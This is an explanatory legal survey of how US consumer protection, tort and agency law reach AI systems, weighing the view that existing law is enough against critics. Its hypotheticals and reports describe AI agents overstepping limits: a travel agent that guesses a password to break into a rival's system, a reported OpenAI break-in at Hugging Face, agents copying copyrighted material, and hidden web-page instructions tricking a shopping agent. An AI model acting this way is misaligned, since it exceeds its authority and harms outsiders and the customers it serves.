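# How existing consumer protection, tort and agency law reaches the behaviour of AI systems

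## What the law asks and who enforces it

Consumer protection statutes ban deceptive and unfair business practices. Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, through carelessness or a defective product. Agency law determines when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf. Legislatures and courts made nearly all of these rules before AI products existed, and for the most part the rules do not depend on what technology a business uses. In the United States, regulators and injured people now invoke them against companies that make or use AI systems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, holds that AI products are not exempt. It said so expressly in a proposed policy statement of July 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

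Several companies may be involved in one AI system. The developer builds and trains the underlying model. The deployer puts a system to use with customers, workers or the public, and often took no part in the training. A company that offers the public a chatbot running on its own model is both. Some systems only produce text for a person to read. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making purchases, sending messages or running code, with little human direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a model's outputs, an agent's decisions and the agent's actions. This distinction is useful in law because a false sentence and an unwanted purchase usually fall under different rules.

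Many current systems are also open-ended, meaning that they have no fixed task and nobody can list their uses and outputs in advance. A general chatbot is open-ended, unlike a program that reads number plates. The difference matters wherever liability depends on what a company should have expected.

### Deception and unfairness

In the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914), the U.S. Congress created the FTC and banned unfair methods of competition. A 1938 amendment also banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and in consumer cases "Section 5" is shorthand for that second ban. The FTC explained to two senators in 1980 that Congress deliberately chose general words because any list of bad practices would soon have become outdated or left loopholes. Congress instead left the agency to identify such practices case by case, subject to court review.

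The test for deception comes from a policy statement in which the FTC (1983) distilled the decided cases, over the dissent of two commissioners. It has three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumer it would mislead is one acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

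The FTC does not have to show that the seller intended to deceive or that anyone was deceived. An omission counts when the missing information would have kept something else from misleading. The FTC also treats a sale as implying that the product is fit for the purposes for which the seller sells it, so the test applies broadly.

The second element protects sellers from liability for unreasonable readings of their advertisements. The FTC noted that a baker may sell American-made pastry as "Danish pastry" even if a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When an advertisement targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The FTC considers the overall impression, so fine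 print and routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading headline. Obvious exaggeration is usually allowed, but the FTC rejected that defence when a company sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle".

Materiality is often easy to prove because the FTC presumes it for express claims and for information about things like safety, cost or how well a product works. If a claim is material, the FTC also treats injury as likely, so it does not have to prove harm separately.

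Unfairness needs no false claim at all, and here harm does the main work. Under the Act as it now stands, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The 1980 letter explains each part:

- **Substantial injury** usually means lost money, or an unwarranted risk to health or safety. A small harm to a great many people can be enough. Emotional distress ordinarily is not.
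- **Reasonable avoidance** turns on whether the seller created or exploited an obstacle to free choice. In one old case a company's servicemen dismantled home furnaces and refused to put them back together until the owners agreed to buy parts or services.
- **Countervailing benefits** include lower prices and the like. The FTC also counts the costs of a remedy, among them weaker incentives to innovate.

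The history of the cost-benefit test still affects how boldly the FTC acts. In the 1970s the agency used its unfairness power against practices that it thought offended public policy, and Congress objected. In 1994 Congress wrote the principles of the 1980 letter into the Act. A later FTC account of the doctrine describes both the letter and the 1994 change as a return to cost-benefit analysis. Public policy can now serve as evidence of unfairness but not as the primary basis for finding it. The agency hardly used the power during the 1990s but later took it up again.

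### Who can sue, and for what

Only the federal government can enforce Section 5. The FTC's overview of its enforcement powers (FTC, 2025) lists none for state authorities or private parties under the Act's consumer protection provisions. A customer misled by a chatbot therefore cannot sue under Section 5. Some businesses are also outside the FTC's authority, including banks, airlines and common carriers such as railways.

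When the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, it can issue a complaint and try the case before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners, and the company can then take the case to a federal court of appeals. If the FTC wins, it issues a cease-and-desist order. The FTC can instead go straight to a federal court and ask for an injunction.

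Getting money is harder. For years the FTC asked courts for refunds along with the injunction, and in one case against a payday lender it obtained an order for $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award and held that the power to seek an injunction does not include the power to seek refunds. The FTC must now normally finish its administrative case first. It then has to bring a second suit and prove that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That looks like a demanding standard for a case in which an AI system misled customers and nobody at the company planned it. (If the company broke a specific FTC rule, the agency can seek redress without proving what the company knew.)

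Civil penalties also apply only in narrow circumstances. A company owes them if it violates a final order against it, or if it breaks an FTC rule when it knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule prohibited the conduct. It can also owe them for a practice that the FTC has condemned in a litigated case against another party, if it actually knew the practice was unlawful. The Act expressly excludes consent orders from this last route, so the FTC cannot use one AI company's settlement to collect penalties from its competitors for doing the same thing. The text of the Act caps each penalty at $10,000, which the FTC adjusts every year for inflation. Under Section 5, a company whose AI product deceives customers for the first time, in a way that no rule covers, will often face at most an order to stop.

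Every state has at least one consumer protection law, and many copy the wording of Section 5 of the FTC Act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform's *French Fries to Fossil Fuels* (2023), a business group's critique of recent suits under these laws, lists who brings them: state officials, local governments in some states, and private litigants suing alone or as a class. An attorney general can typically ask for an injunction, restitution and civil penalties. In many states a private plaintiff can recover damages and legal fees, and sometimes a multiple of the loss.

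According to *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws*, no two states appear to have identical statutes. They vary in whether they cover only household purchases and whether a consumer must warn the business before suing, among other things. Justia's fifty-state survey, *Consumer Protection Laws*, reports that California's unfair competition law lets a person who has lost money or property seek an injunction, including on behalf of a class, but not damages. (Another California consumer statute does allow damages.) The survey also reports that Colorado lets consumers sue but bars class actions in its state courts for the remedies its statute provides. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, evaluated every state's law in *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018) and found significant gaps or weaknesses in almost all of them. How much a business pays for a chatbot's false statement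 may therefore depend heavily on the state.

### Carelessness, defective products and acting for another

An injured person can bring a tort claim without a regulator's help. The usual remedy is damages. Judges made most of this law, and each state has its own version, but the outlines are similar across the country.

To win in negligence a plaintiff must prove four elements:

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to take reasonable care.
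2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in its place.
3. **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two is close enough for the law to recognise.
4. **Harm.** The plaintiff suffered a kind of loss for which negligence law gives compensation.

Foreseeability means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. It matters to the first three because it can determine whether a duty exists, how much care was reasonable, and whether the causal link is close enough. Open-ended systems make foreseeability hard to judge, since a developer may foresee that its model will sometimes go wrong without foreseeing how.

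Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product is liable for the injuries that the defect causes, however careful the seller was. Courts in most states recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in one item, such as a crack in a bottle. A design defect affects every item, because the design itself is unreasonably dangerous; courts disagree about how to test for that. The third kind is a failure to give adequate warnings or instructions. These rules apply only to products, and whether software counts as a product is contested.

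Agency law deals with people who act through others. A legal agent is a person or firm with authority to act for another, called the principal. If a legal agent makes a contract within that authority, the contract binds the principal. The authority can be actual, because the principal granted it, or apparent, because the principal's conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe it existed. For example, a shop is usually bound by a counter clerk's ordinary sales even if it privately told the clerk not to make them. The central rule for torts is that an employer is liable for those its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it hired and supervised them with care. A business is usually not liable in this way for an independent contractor's torts.

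Agency law assumes that the agent is a human being or a firm with duties of its own. Software is not a legal person, so an AI agent cannot be a legal agent in the strict sense, and separate rules cover contracts that software makes. Courts instead have to decide whether to treat an AI system's act as the act of a particular person or company (attribution).

### How much each stage of a case proves

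Most developments in a lawsuit don't decide who was right, though news reports tend to present them all as if they did. This matters more than usual in AI disputes because so many have ended early or are still at an early stage.

| Stage | What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A plaintiff or regulator sets out its accusations | Only that someone has made them |
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California state courts) | A judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then give a remedy | If the case survives, that the legal theory is good enough to continue; nothing about the facts |
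| Summary judgment | After the sides exchange evidence, a judge asks whether any factual dispute needs a trial | If the judge grants it, who wins on that evidence; if not, only that a trial must follow |
| Verdict | A jury finds the facts and applies the law as the judge explained it | Who won this case; another jury may differ |
| Appeal | A higher court reviews the rulings of law | A precedent, which lower courts in that jurisdiction must follow |
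| Settlement | The parties end the case on terms they choose | Nothing about the law, and often no admission |
| Consent order | A company accepts a regulator's order | Duties for that company alone |

Other judges may find a trial judge's opinion persuasive, but they are free to disagree with it. Even an appellate ruling binds only courts in its own jurisdiction. Tort law is state law, so a ruling by Ohio's highest court does not bind a court in Texas, and a federal court's prediction of how Ohio's courts would rule does not bind those courts.

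Much of the FTC's record on AI consists of consent orders, which deserve particular caution because no court tests their legal theory and a later commission can set them aside. A company signs a consent order without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC then takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that by the end of 2025 Ferguson chaired the agency and it had set the order aside.

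Policy statements carry less legal weight than their tone may suggest, because they tell businesses how an agency reads the law, and courts can read it differently. The unfairness test now binds the FTC because Congress put it in the Act, fourteen years after the letter to the senators. A proposed statement carries even less weight. The July 2026 proposal would treat a company as likely to deceive if it steers its AI system's outputs away from what users reasonably expect and does not adequately disclose this. The FTC took comments until the end of that month. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

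### The travel firm

Suppose a travel firm gives its customers an AI agent that answers questions and books trips. The firm is the deployer, and it licenses the model from a developer. A customer asks about cancelling, and the agent wrongly replies that the firm refunds any ticket within thirty days. The customer relies on this answer and asks for a flight to Portland, Oregon, but the agent buys a ticket to Portland, Maine. On another occasion, when instructed to find the lowest fare, the agent guesses a password and enters a rival firm's computer system to read its prices. Nobody at the travel firm or the developer told it to do that.

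- **The refund rule:** deception, under Section 5 and state consumer protection law.
- **The wrong ticket:** contract and agency law, which decide whether the purchase binds the customer or leaves the firm with the cost.
- **The break-in:** the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and possibly negligence.

Small changes in the facts would change who can act. The FTC could pursue the travel firm over the refund rule, but not an airline whose AI agent said the same thing, because the FTC Act exempts airlines. The customer could not sue under Section 5 in either case and would have to look to state law.

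The break-in fits existing law least well of the three. Ferguson argued in September 2026 that an AI agent is a tool, and that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. That comparison works well enough for the ticket, because the customer asked for one and the firm supplied the means of buying it. It works less well for the break-in, which no one asked for. The hacking statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission, and the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that autumn that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to AI agents, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. To settle the question, an appellate court would have to decide whether a company intends an entry that its AI agent chose unprompted, or Congress would have to rewrite the statute.

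## The view that existing law is enough

Supporters of this view would treat the travel firm's troubles as three familiar disputes, over a false statement about refunds, a mistaken purchase and a break-in, and would say that courts and regulators already have the rules they need. They accept that nobody yet knows how some of those rules apply to AI, but they don't think legislatures should answer in advance with statutes written for AI. They include federal enforcers and scholars of the common law (the law that judges make by deciding cases), and the two groups have rather different reasons. Their case rests on policy statements, testimony and scholarship, and the court decisions they cite mostly concern older technologies.

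### No exemption and no special regime

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chairman, was a commissioner when he dissented from the 2024 settlement with Rytr, an AI writing company. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that the law should punish people who lie, cheat and steal with generative AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment". He added that Congress had told the FTC to enforce a ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but had given it no power to regulate AI. If enforcing the ban happened to catch some conduct involving AI, "so be it", but he said the agency should not "bend the law to get at AI". On the same day, he supported a case against another company for deceiving customers about what its AI could do.

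Ferguson's dissent illustrates the method. The question was whether a company breaks Section 5 by supplying a tool that customers could use to deceive others. Ferguson relied on cases about other goods. In 1922 the Supreme Court held a clothing maker responsible for supplying shops with falsely labelled garments, even though the shops knew the truth. In 1963 an appeals court held the Waltham Watch Company liable because it knew that a licensee was using its name to mislead buyers. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold sellers of video recorders liable under copyright law merely because buyers could use the machines to make illegal copies. Ferguson concluded that supplying a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses breaks Section 5 only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it unlawfully. The same rule would apply to a printer or a word processor.

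In March 2026 Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, added an economic argument, speaking for himself and not for the commission. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), he said that tackling deception is critical to the broad adoption of any new product, so enforcement helps an honest AI industry grow, while condemning a service because someone could misuse it hinders that growth. He does support narrow rules that rest on strong evidence, address a clearly defined market failure and stay within the authority that Congress has given. The FTC has begun with a study of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers, and has ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor possible harm. According to *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*, a legal commentary on JD Supra, the agency will now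 bring AI cases only when it believes it has concrete evidence of an actual unfair or deceptive practice.

The commissioners defended this approach before a Senate committee in April 2026. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) described the agency as a "cop on the beat". Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reported that Ferguson promised to use existing powers against deceptive claims about AI and fraud that uses it. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), he told the senators that general regulation of AI at this early stage, on the European Union's model, was "a recipe for killing innovation". He also said that FTC economists had made a preliminary estimate of the costs of an unpublished AI rule from the previous administration, and he called those costs "staggering". Senator Ted Cruz cited press reports of more than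 $65 billion over ten years. The FTC treats the analysis as privileged, so outsiders cannot check the figure, which would in any case mean little without an estimate of the benefits.

The enforcers mainly defend the existing prohibitions, and they admit that the remedies fall short. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's power to recover consumers' money, and both commissioners asked Congress to restore it. At the same hearing Ferguson also called for a national framework to protect children, communities and creators. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* explains that the administration's version comes with efforts to displace state AI laws. Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*, a law firm's account, adds that Ferguson called Section 5 "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy.

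The proposed policy statement of July 2026 is also somewhat at odds with the warning against bending the law. Opponents consider the statement unconstitutional regulation of speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI 'Ideological Bias' Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026). Ferguson could answer that undisclosed steering is ordinary deception by omission, but that depends on what users actually expect.

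### Old wrongs and new tools

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), by a law professor at the University of Nebraska, is the fullest scholarly defence of this view. It begins with a historical pattern in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson finds this pattern in the reception of the printing press, comic books and passenger elevators. Elevators are the closest of the three to AI systems, since an elevator could kill its users.

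When people were hurt in early passenger elevators, courts mostly applied ordinary negligence law. Builders had to use sound materials and take due care, and following industry custom was not enough to protect them from liability. Legislatures then added specific rules about operators. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, which is slower than walking pace. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Automatic elevators eventually made these rules pointless, but the duty of reasonable care did not need to be amended.

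Courts did adapt, but slowly. In 1895 a Wisconsin plaintiff sued an elevator manufacturer and lost, because the plaintiff had no contract with it. The court could have waived that requirement by classing elevators as "imminently dangerous", but declined to. New York's highest court opened the way for such claims in 1916 in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.*, a case about a car with a defective wheel, and other states followed. The new rule has lasted, but it came too late for many people who were hurt in the meantime.

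Dickinson then argues that general law defines a wrong by what one person does to another, whatever tool they use. Attacking someone with a 3D-printed gun is assault, just as attacking them with a sword is. Defamation requires someone to publish a false and damaging statement through some fault, but it does not require a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a telephone directory that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson argues that, by the same reasoning, a developer is liable for a chatbot's defamatory statement if a defective design produced it, or if the developer learns of the statement and keeps publishing it despite being able to correct it. Similarly, in 2007 New York's highest court extended the tort of conversion, which covers wrongful taking of another's property, to digital property.

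He writes that new technology "very often" requires some legal innovation, but that courts can usually supply it by working out where the technology fits.

### Self-driving vehicles

The argument that existing law is enough is harder to defend for self-driving vehicles, because sometimes nobody can find the fault that caused a crash. Product liability applies if the cause was faulty programming or inadequate instructions, and negligence applies if the driver of a partly automated car was careless. But Dickinson imagines a car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hits another vehicle. The cause could be a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseeable interaction between several subsystems. A plaintiff who cannot show which it was may be unable to prove either negligence or a defect.

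One response is to leave the law unchanged, so that a victim who cannot prove a wrong recovers nothing. Dickinson accepts that this can be harsh, but thinks private insurance would cover such losses more efficiently than liability without fault.

A court could instead use *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under this doctrine, the court presumes carelessness if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only when someone in the defendant's position has been careless, and the defendant then has to show that it took adequate care. In the classic case, from 1863, a barrel fell on a pedestrian outside a flour dealer's window. The litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars is probably the best precedent for the view that existing law is enough, because it combined software, physical injury and a gap in the proof much like the one that AI creates. In 2013 a federal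 judge let the litigation go forward although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug, but the judge did not decide that Toyota was liable. The doctrine also depends on knowing why such accidents ordinarily happen, and there may be no such experience with a new kind of AI system.

Courts could also impose strict liability, as they do for manufacturing defects. David Vladeck, a law professor, has proposed this for fully autonomous machines when nobody can assign fault.

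The last option is a new measure of reasonableness proposed by another legal scholar, Mihailis Diamantis. An AI system would count as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems that perform the same task. Suppose that over a fixed distance human drivers cause ten injuries and automated cars cause four, and that automated cars do a fifth of the driving. If the weights are shares of distance driven, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so a system that causes six injuries passes. Once automated cars do four-fifths of the driving, the average falls to 5.2 and the same system fails. The court doesn't have to learn why the car behaved as it did, and the standard becomes stricter as the technology improves.

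Dickinson does not choose among these options and says there may be room for several. That is reasonable for a scholar, but it makes the view that existing law is enough harder to defend. The victim of the phantom-obstacle crash would recover nothing under the first option and full damages under strict liability. A court could adopt either without a new statute, so both count as existing law in his sense. He also praises general law for its predictability, but a manufacturer deciding today whether to sell such a car cannot tell which rule will apply.

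### Why early statutes go wrong

Dickinson's first argument against legislating early is that nobody can collect all the knowledge that good rules require. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that lawmakers writing rules for self-driving cars would need to know the technical facts, and also how much risk different people accept, how they trade safety against convenience, and what the roads and weather are like in each place. He points out that researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, after at least a century of interest. A legislature that acts anyway turns its guess into a legal duty that is hard to repeal.

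Lawmakers also depend on the industry for expertise, which lets large companies shape rules that they can meet but smaller rivals cannot. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law, which industry lobbyists helped soften. He adds that officials enforce selectively, sometimes for political reasons or to advance their careers.

This last argument does little to help the enforcers, because Section 5 gives the FTC wide discretion and the agency reversed itself on Rytr after its membership changed. Dickinson gives much better reasons for trusting courts than for trusting the FTC.

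He also relies on the difference between rules and standards. A rule, such as a posted speed limit, fixes the content of the law in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a later decision-maker to work out what it required in a particular case. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more effort to write and standards take more effort to predict and apply. If the facts change quickly, lawmakers have to keep rewriting their rules, so standards become preferable.

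Dickinson's main cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute that might apply to the travel firm's break-in. Congress had sophisticated hackers in mind in 1986, but ten years later it extended the Act to practically every computer connected to the internet. The ban on "exceeding authorized access" then arguably covered an employee who checked personal email at work, until the Supreme Court narrowed it by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). This history shows a statute outliving the assumptions behind it. It is weaker evidence for standards over rules, because the trouble came from vague wording, not too much detail. Vague wording also caused trouble in Montana, which replaced numerical daytime speed limits with a reasonableness test in 1995. The state's supreme court struck the test down three years later because drivers could not tell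 what it prohibited. Broad wording is easier to defend where the usual consequence is damages or an order to stop, as in tort law and under Section 5, than where the state punishes people.

### Is case-by-case law too slow?

Lawsuits take years and settle one dispute at a time, while AI products change within months. Dickinson responds that critics who raise this objection compare real courts with an idealized legislature. Before a US agency can issue a rule, it must write economic and legal analyses, take public comments and prepare for a court challenge. By the time the rule takes effect, companies may have moved on to a different product.

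The reply is stronger if one separates a duty from what it requires in detail. The duty of care and the ban on deception bind a company from the day it launches a new kind of product, even though the details take time to settle. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to take care before any judge has ruled on a product like its own. A new AI statute imposes nothing until it passes, and courts then have to interpret it too. The Supreme Court first considered the hacking statute thirty-five years after Congress enacted it.

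This seems a good answer for limited harms that money can repair, because everyone else can learn from the first few cases. It is a worse answer for very large or irreversible harm. Dickinson endorses "permissionless innovation", a phrase he takes from the writer Adam Thierer, meaning that new technology may proceed until it demonstrably causes harm. Under that policy, some people are always injured first. With elevators, those were the few people in or near the car. How acceptable the policy is for AI depends on how much damage a system can do before the first judgment.

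### What the view predicts

If existing law is enough, courts should be able to fit AI into existing legal categories. They would reason from earlier cases to decide whether a chatbot is a product, or who legally made a purchase carried out by an AI agent. Over time, courts in different states would reach broadly similar answers. Lasting disagreement among those courts would count against the view, as would repeated rulings that only a legislature can resolve such questions.

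If existing law is enough, remedies should also arrive in time to be useful. Victims should receive compensation while they still need it, and courts should issue orders before the company has replaced the product. The FTC's commissioners have pleaded for the power to recover money, which is early evidence against this prediction for the FTC, though state and private suits may fill the gap.

Finally, if existing law is enough, few harms should be left without a defendant. Dickinson is willing to let some losses stay with the people who suffer them, so he does not predict that there will be none. But if courts often find that a person suffered a real injury and that neither the developer, the deployer nor the user was at fault, existing law will have resolved those cases mostly by leaving victims to insure themselves. Appellate decisions about harm that an AI system caused in a way nobody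 chose would do the most to settle the matter. The closest decision so far, the Toyota ruling, came from a trial court.

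## The views that it does too little or too much

Two groups of critics reject the view that existing law is enough, for opposite reasons. One expects AI systems to cause harm for which nobody is liable. The other thinks regulators and courts already have too much power to punish AI companies for products that are mostly useful. Both could be right, because they are largely talking about different laws. The first group is mostly concerned with gaps in tort and criminal law, and the second with overreach by the FTC and the states. Neither can point to many court decisions about AI, so both rely on scholarship, advocacy and comments to agencies.

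### How responsibility could disappear

Those who see a gap in existing law argue that courts normally find fault by looking for a person who intended the harm or should have foreseen it. AI agents make intent and foreseeability harder to show, because a person sets the goal but the software chooses the means. Several people and companies also contribute to any one action, and each can deny making the decisive choice.

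The travel firm's AI agent broke into a rival's computer system to compare fares. The customer only wanted a cheap ticket, the firm never told the agent to enter anyone's computer, and the developer, which trained a general model, may not have known that a travel firm would use it this way. The rival has clearly been wronged, but it may struggle to show that any of the three intended the break-in or should have expected it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warned that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That is a prediction, since courts have not decided such cases. It is most plausible for the federal hacking statute, which requires intent, and less plausible for negligence, because the rival could argue that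 the firm was careless to let an AI agent act on the internet without limits.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, give a fuller version of the argument. By fluid agency they mean behaviour that is partly random, that changes in response to the user and that adapts to new settings. They argue that courts have coped with AI so far because one of two things has usually held steady: either the user controlled the output, or the maker could foresee how people would use the system. Someone who drafts a contract with a chatbot can read the draft before signing, so a court would probably hold that person responsible for the errors. A company that sells a diagnostic tool with one medical purpose can foresee how it might fail. With an AI agent, both control and foresight may be missing, for three reasons:

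- The user's control can be an illusion. A beginner who asks for computer code may publish it without being able to spot its security flaws.
- The user and the system influence each other over a long exchange, until nobody can tell where a particular step came from.
- The system drifts into uses that its maker did not plan. A tool for drafting contracts may end up forecasting a company's finances.

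On this account, sometimes nobody is liable, which Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. In other cases the nearest person takes the blame, however little control they had, which Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A company that profits from an AI system may also escape liability for what the system does, because the rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do does not cover software.

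Mukherjee and Chang's examples are weaker than their theory. They illustrate the crumple zone with a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Autopilot switched on. But a plea doesn't test a legal theory, and drivers using Autopilot are supposed to keep watching the road. They illustrate the corporate gap with an imagined hiring system that gradually learns to discriminate. Yet they also note that US anti-discrimination law holds employers responsible for software that disadvantages a protected group, even if a vendor built it. Anti-discrimination law therefore already covers the gap in agency law that this example shows.

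A companion paper, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), follows one imaginary case through the available claims. A user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and it launches other AI agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software. The user did not choose what to copy, so direct infringement is hard to prove, and a general request does not show the knowledge needed to hold the user liable for someone else's infringement. The developer can argue that its model has many lawful uses. Together, these familiar defences could leave the copyright owner with nobody to sue.

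One of the paper's real cases fits its argument less well. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. The paper presents this as a liability puzzle, since there was no driver to blame. But investigators found the cause, and it looks like an ordinary design fault. The software misclassified the collision and began a pre-programmed manoeuvre that was wrong for the situation.

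Other scholars think the doctrine is more flexible than the gap argument implies. Gervais and Nay, as summarised by the law firm Jones Walker, point out that courts have never needed to see inside a defendant's mind. Courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that today's AI agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume. These arguments seem convincing for negligence and product liability, where the issue is what a company built or released. They help less with crimes that require intent, because courts normally base a corporation's intent on that of a human employee.

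Consumer protection law may have a different gap when an AI agent does the shopping. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports an argument by Christoph Busch, a law professor in Germany, about European Union rules that require sellers to disclose information. Those rules depend on a person reading and weighing the information. If an agent is shopping, a person may never read it, and hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into buying something the customer did not want.

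### Dropping fault, or finding it in the software

The two papers by Mukherjee and Chang propose different remedies. *Fluid Agency* recommends that courts stop trying to separate the human's contribution from the machine's when nobody can do it reliably. Responsibility would go to whoever was best placed to manage the risk beforehand. In high-stakes uses, developers would face strict liability and deployers would be responsible for more of what their systems do. A company could reduce its liability by showing that it had assessed the risks, tested the system before release and monitored it afterwards. For common but smaller harms, a fund could pay victims without proof of fault, much as the US vaccine injury programme does. Users would still be liable in negligence for foreseeable misuse.

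*Operational Agency* proposes that courts keep fault as the basis for liability and use technical records to establish it. The paper rejects legal personhood for AI systems, partly because companies could avoid liability by shifting it to a system with no money. Courts would instead treat features of the system as evidence about the people who made and used it.

| What the plaintiff must show | What would serve as evidence | Where to find it |
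|---|---|---|
| Intention | The goal that the system pursues | The scoring rule that it learned to maximise, or the data used to fine-tune it |
| Foreseeability | The system's own predictions | Risk scores and logged warnings |
| Lack of care | The safety design | Filters, human oversight and records of adversarial testing |

The court would then draw a graph of the people, organisations and AI systems involved, and use this evidence to judge how much each human choice contributed to the harm. To test for carelessness, the paper uses a formula from a 1947 case, under which a defendant is careless if they left out a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a system's logs show an estimated 1% chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, so leaving out a $100,000 filter would be careless. Normally the parties have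 to argue about the probability, but here the defendant's own software has estimated it.

This is a promising use of evidence that companies already hold, but the paper goes too far in suggesting that a developer should not be able to deny knowing about risks described in its training data. A large model's training data describes nearly every known risk, so almost any harm would count as foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement would stop limiting liability. Mukherjee and Chang leave the limits of this idea to the courts.

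The proposals are also in tension. If logs and design records let a court trace harm to human choices, the gap is narrower than *Fluid Agency* claims, and the case for abandoning fault is weaker. *Fluid Agency* mentions better evidence as a more conservative alternative and concedes that its arguments rest on capabilities that are "still crystallizing". The choice between the two remedies therefore depends partly on how often the records explain what happened.

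### Repairing liability or regulating before release

Many who see gaps want to keep liability as the main tool and repair it. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes intended to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Two years earlier, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compared developing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to blasting and keeping tigers. People who do these things must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts impose this form of strict liability on activities that are uncommon and can create large risks however careful people are.

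Porcaro (2026) makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, where "ultrahazardous" is an older name for such activities. He was writing after OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. He argues that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the same difficulty, asking whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to outsiders.

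Porcaro's proposal shows that repairing the law can be hard to distinguish from applying it. Courts already have a doctrine for abnormally dangerous activities, so a judge could apply it to AI without waiting for a legislature, and supporters of existing law could fairly count that as a success. The judge would first have to decide which activity is abnormally dangerous, which depends partly on whether it is uncommon, like training a frontier model, or common, like asking a chatbot to book a flight.

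Some legislators would rather change the law themselves. Stanciuc reports on a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they do not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, weighs several approaches to harm from autonomous AI and calls for research into combining them.

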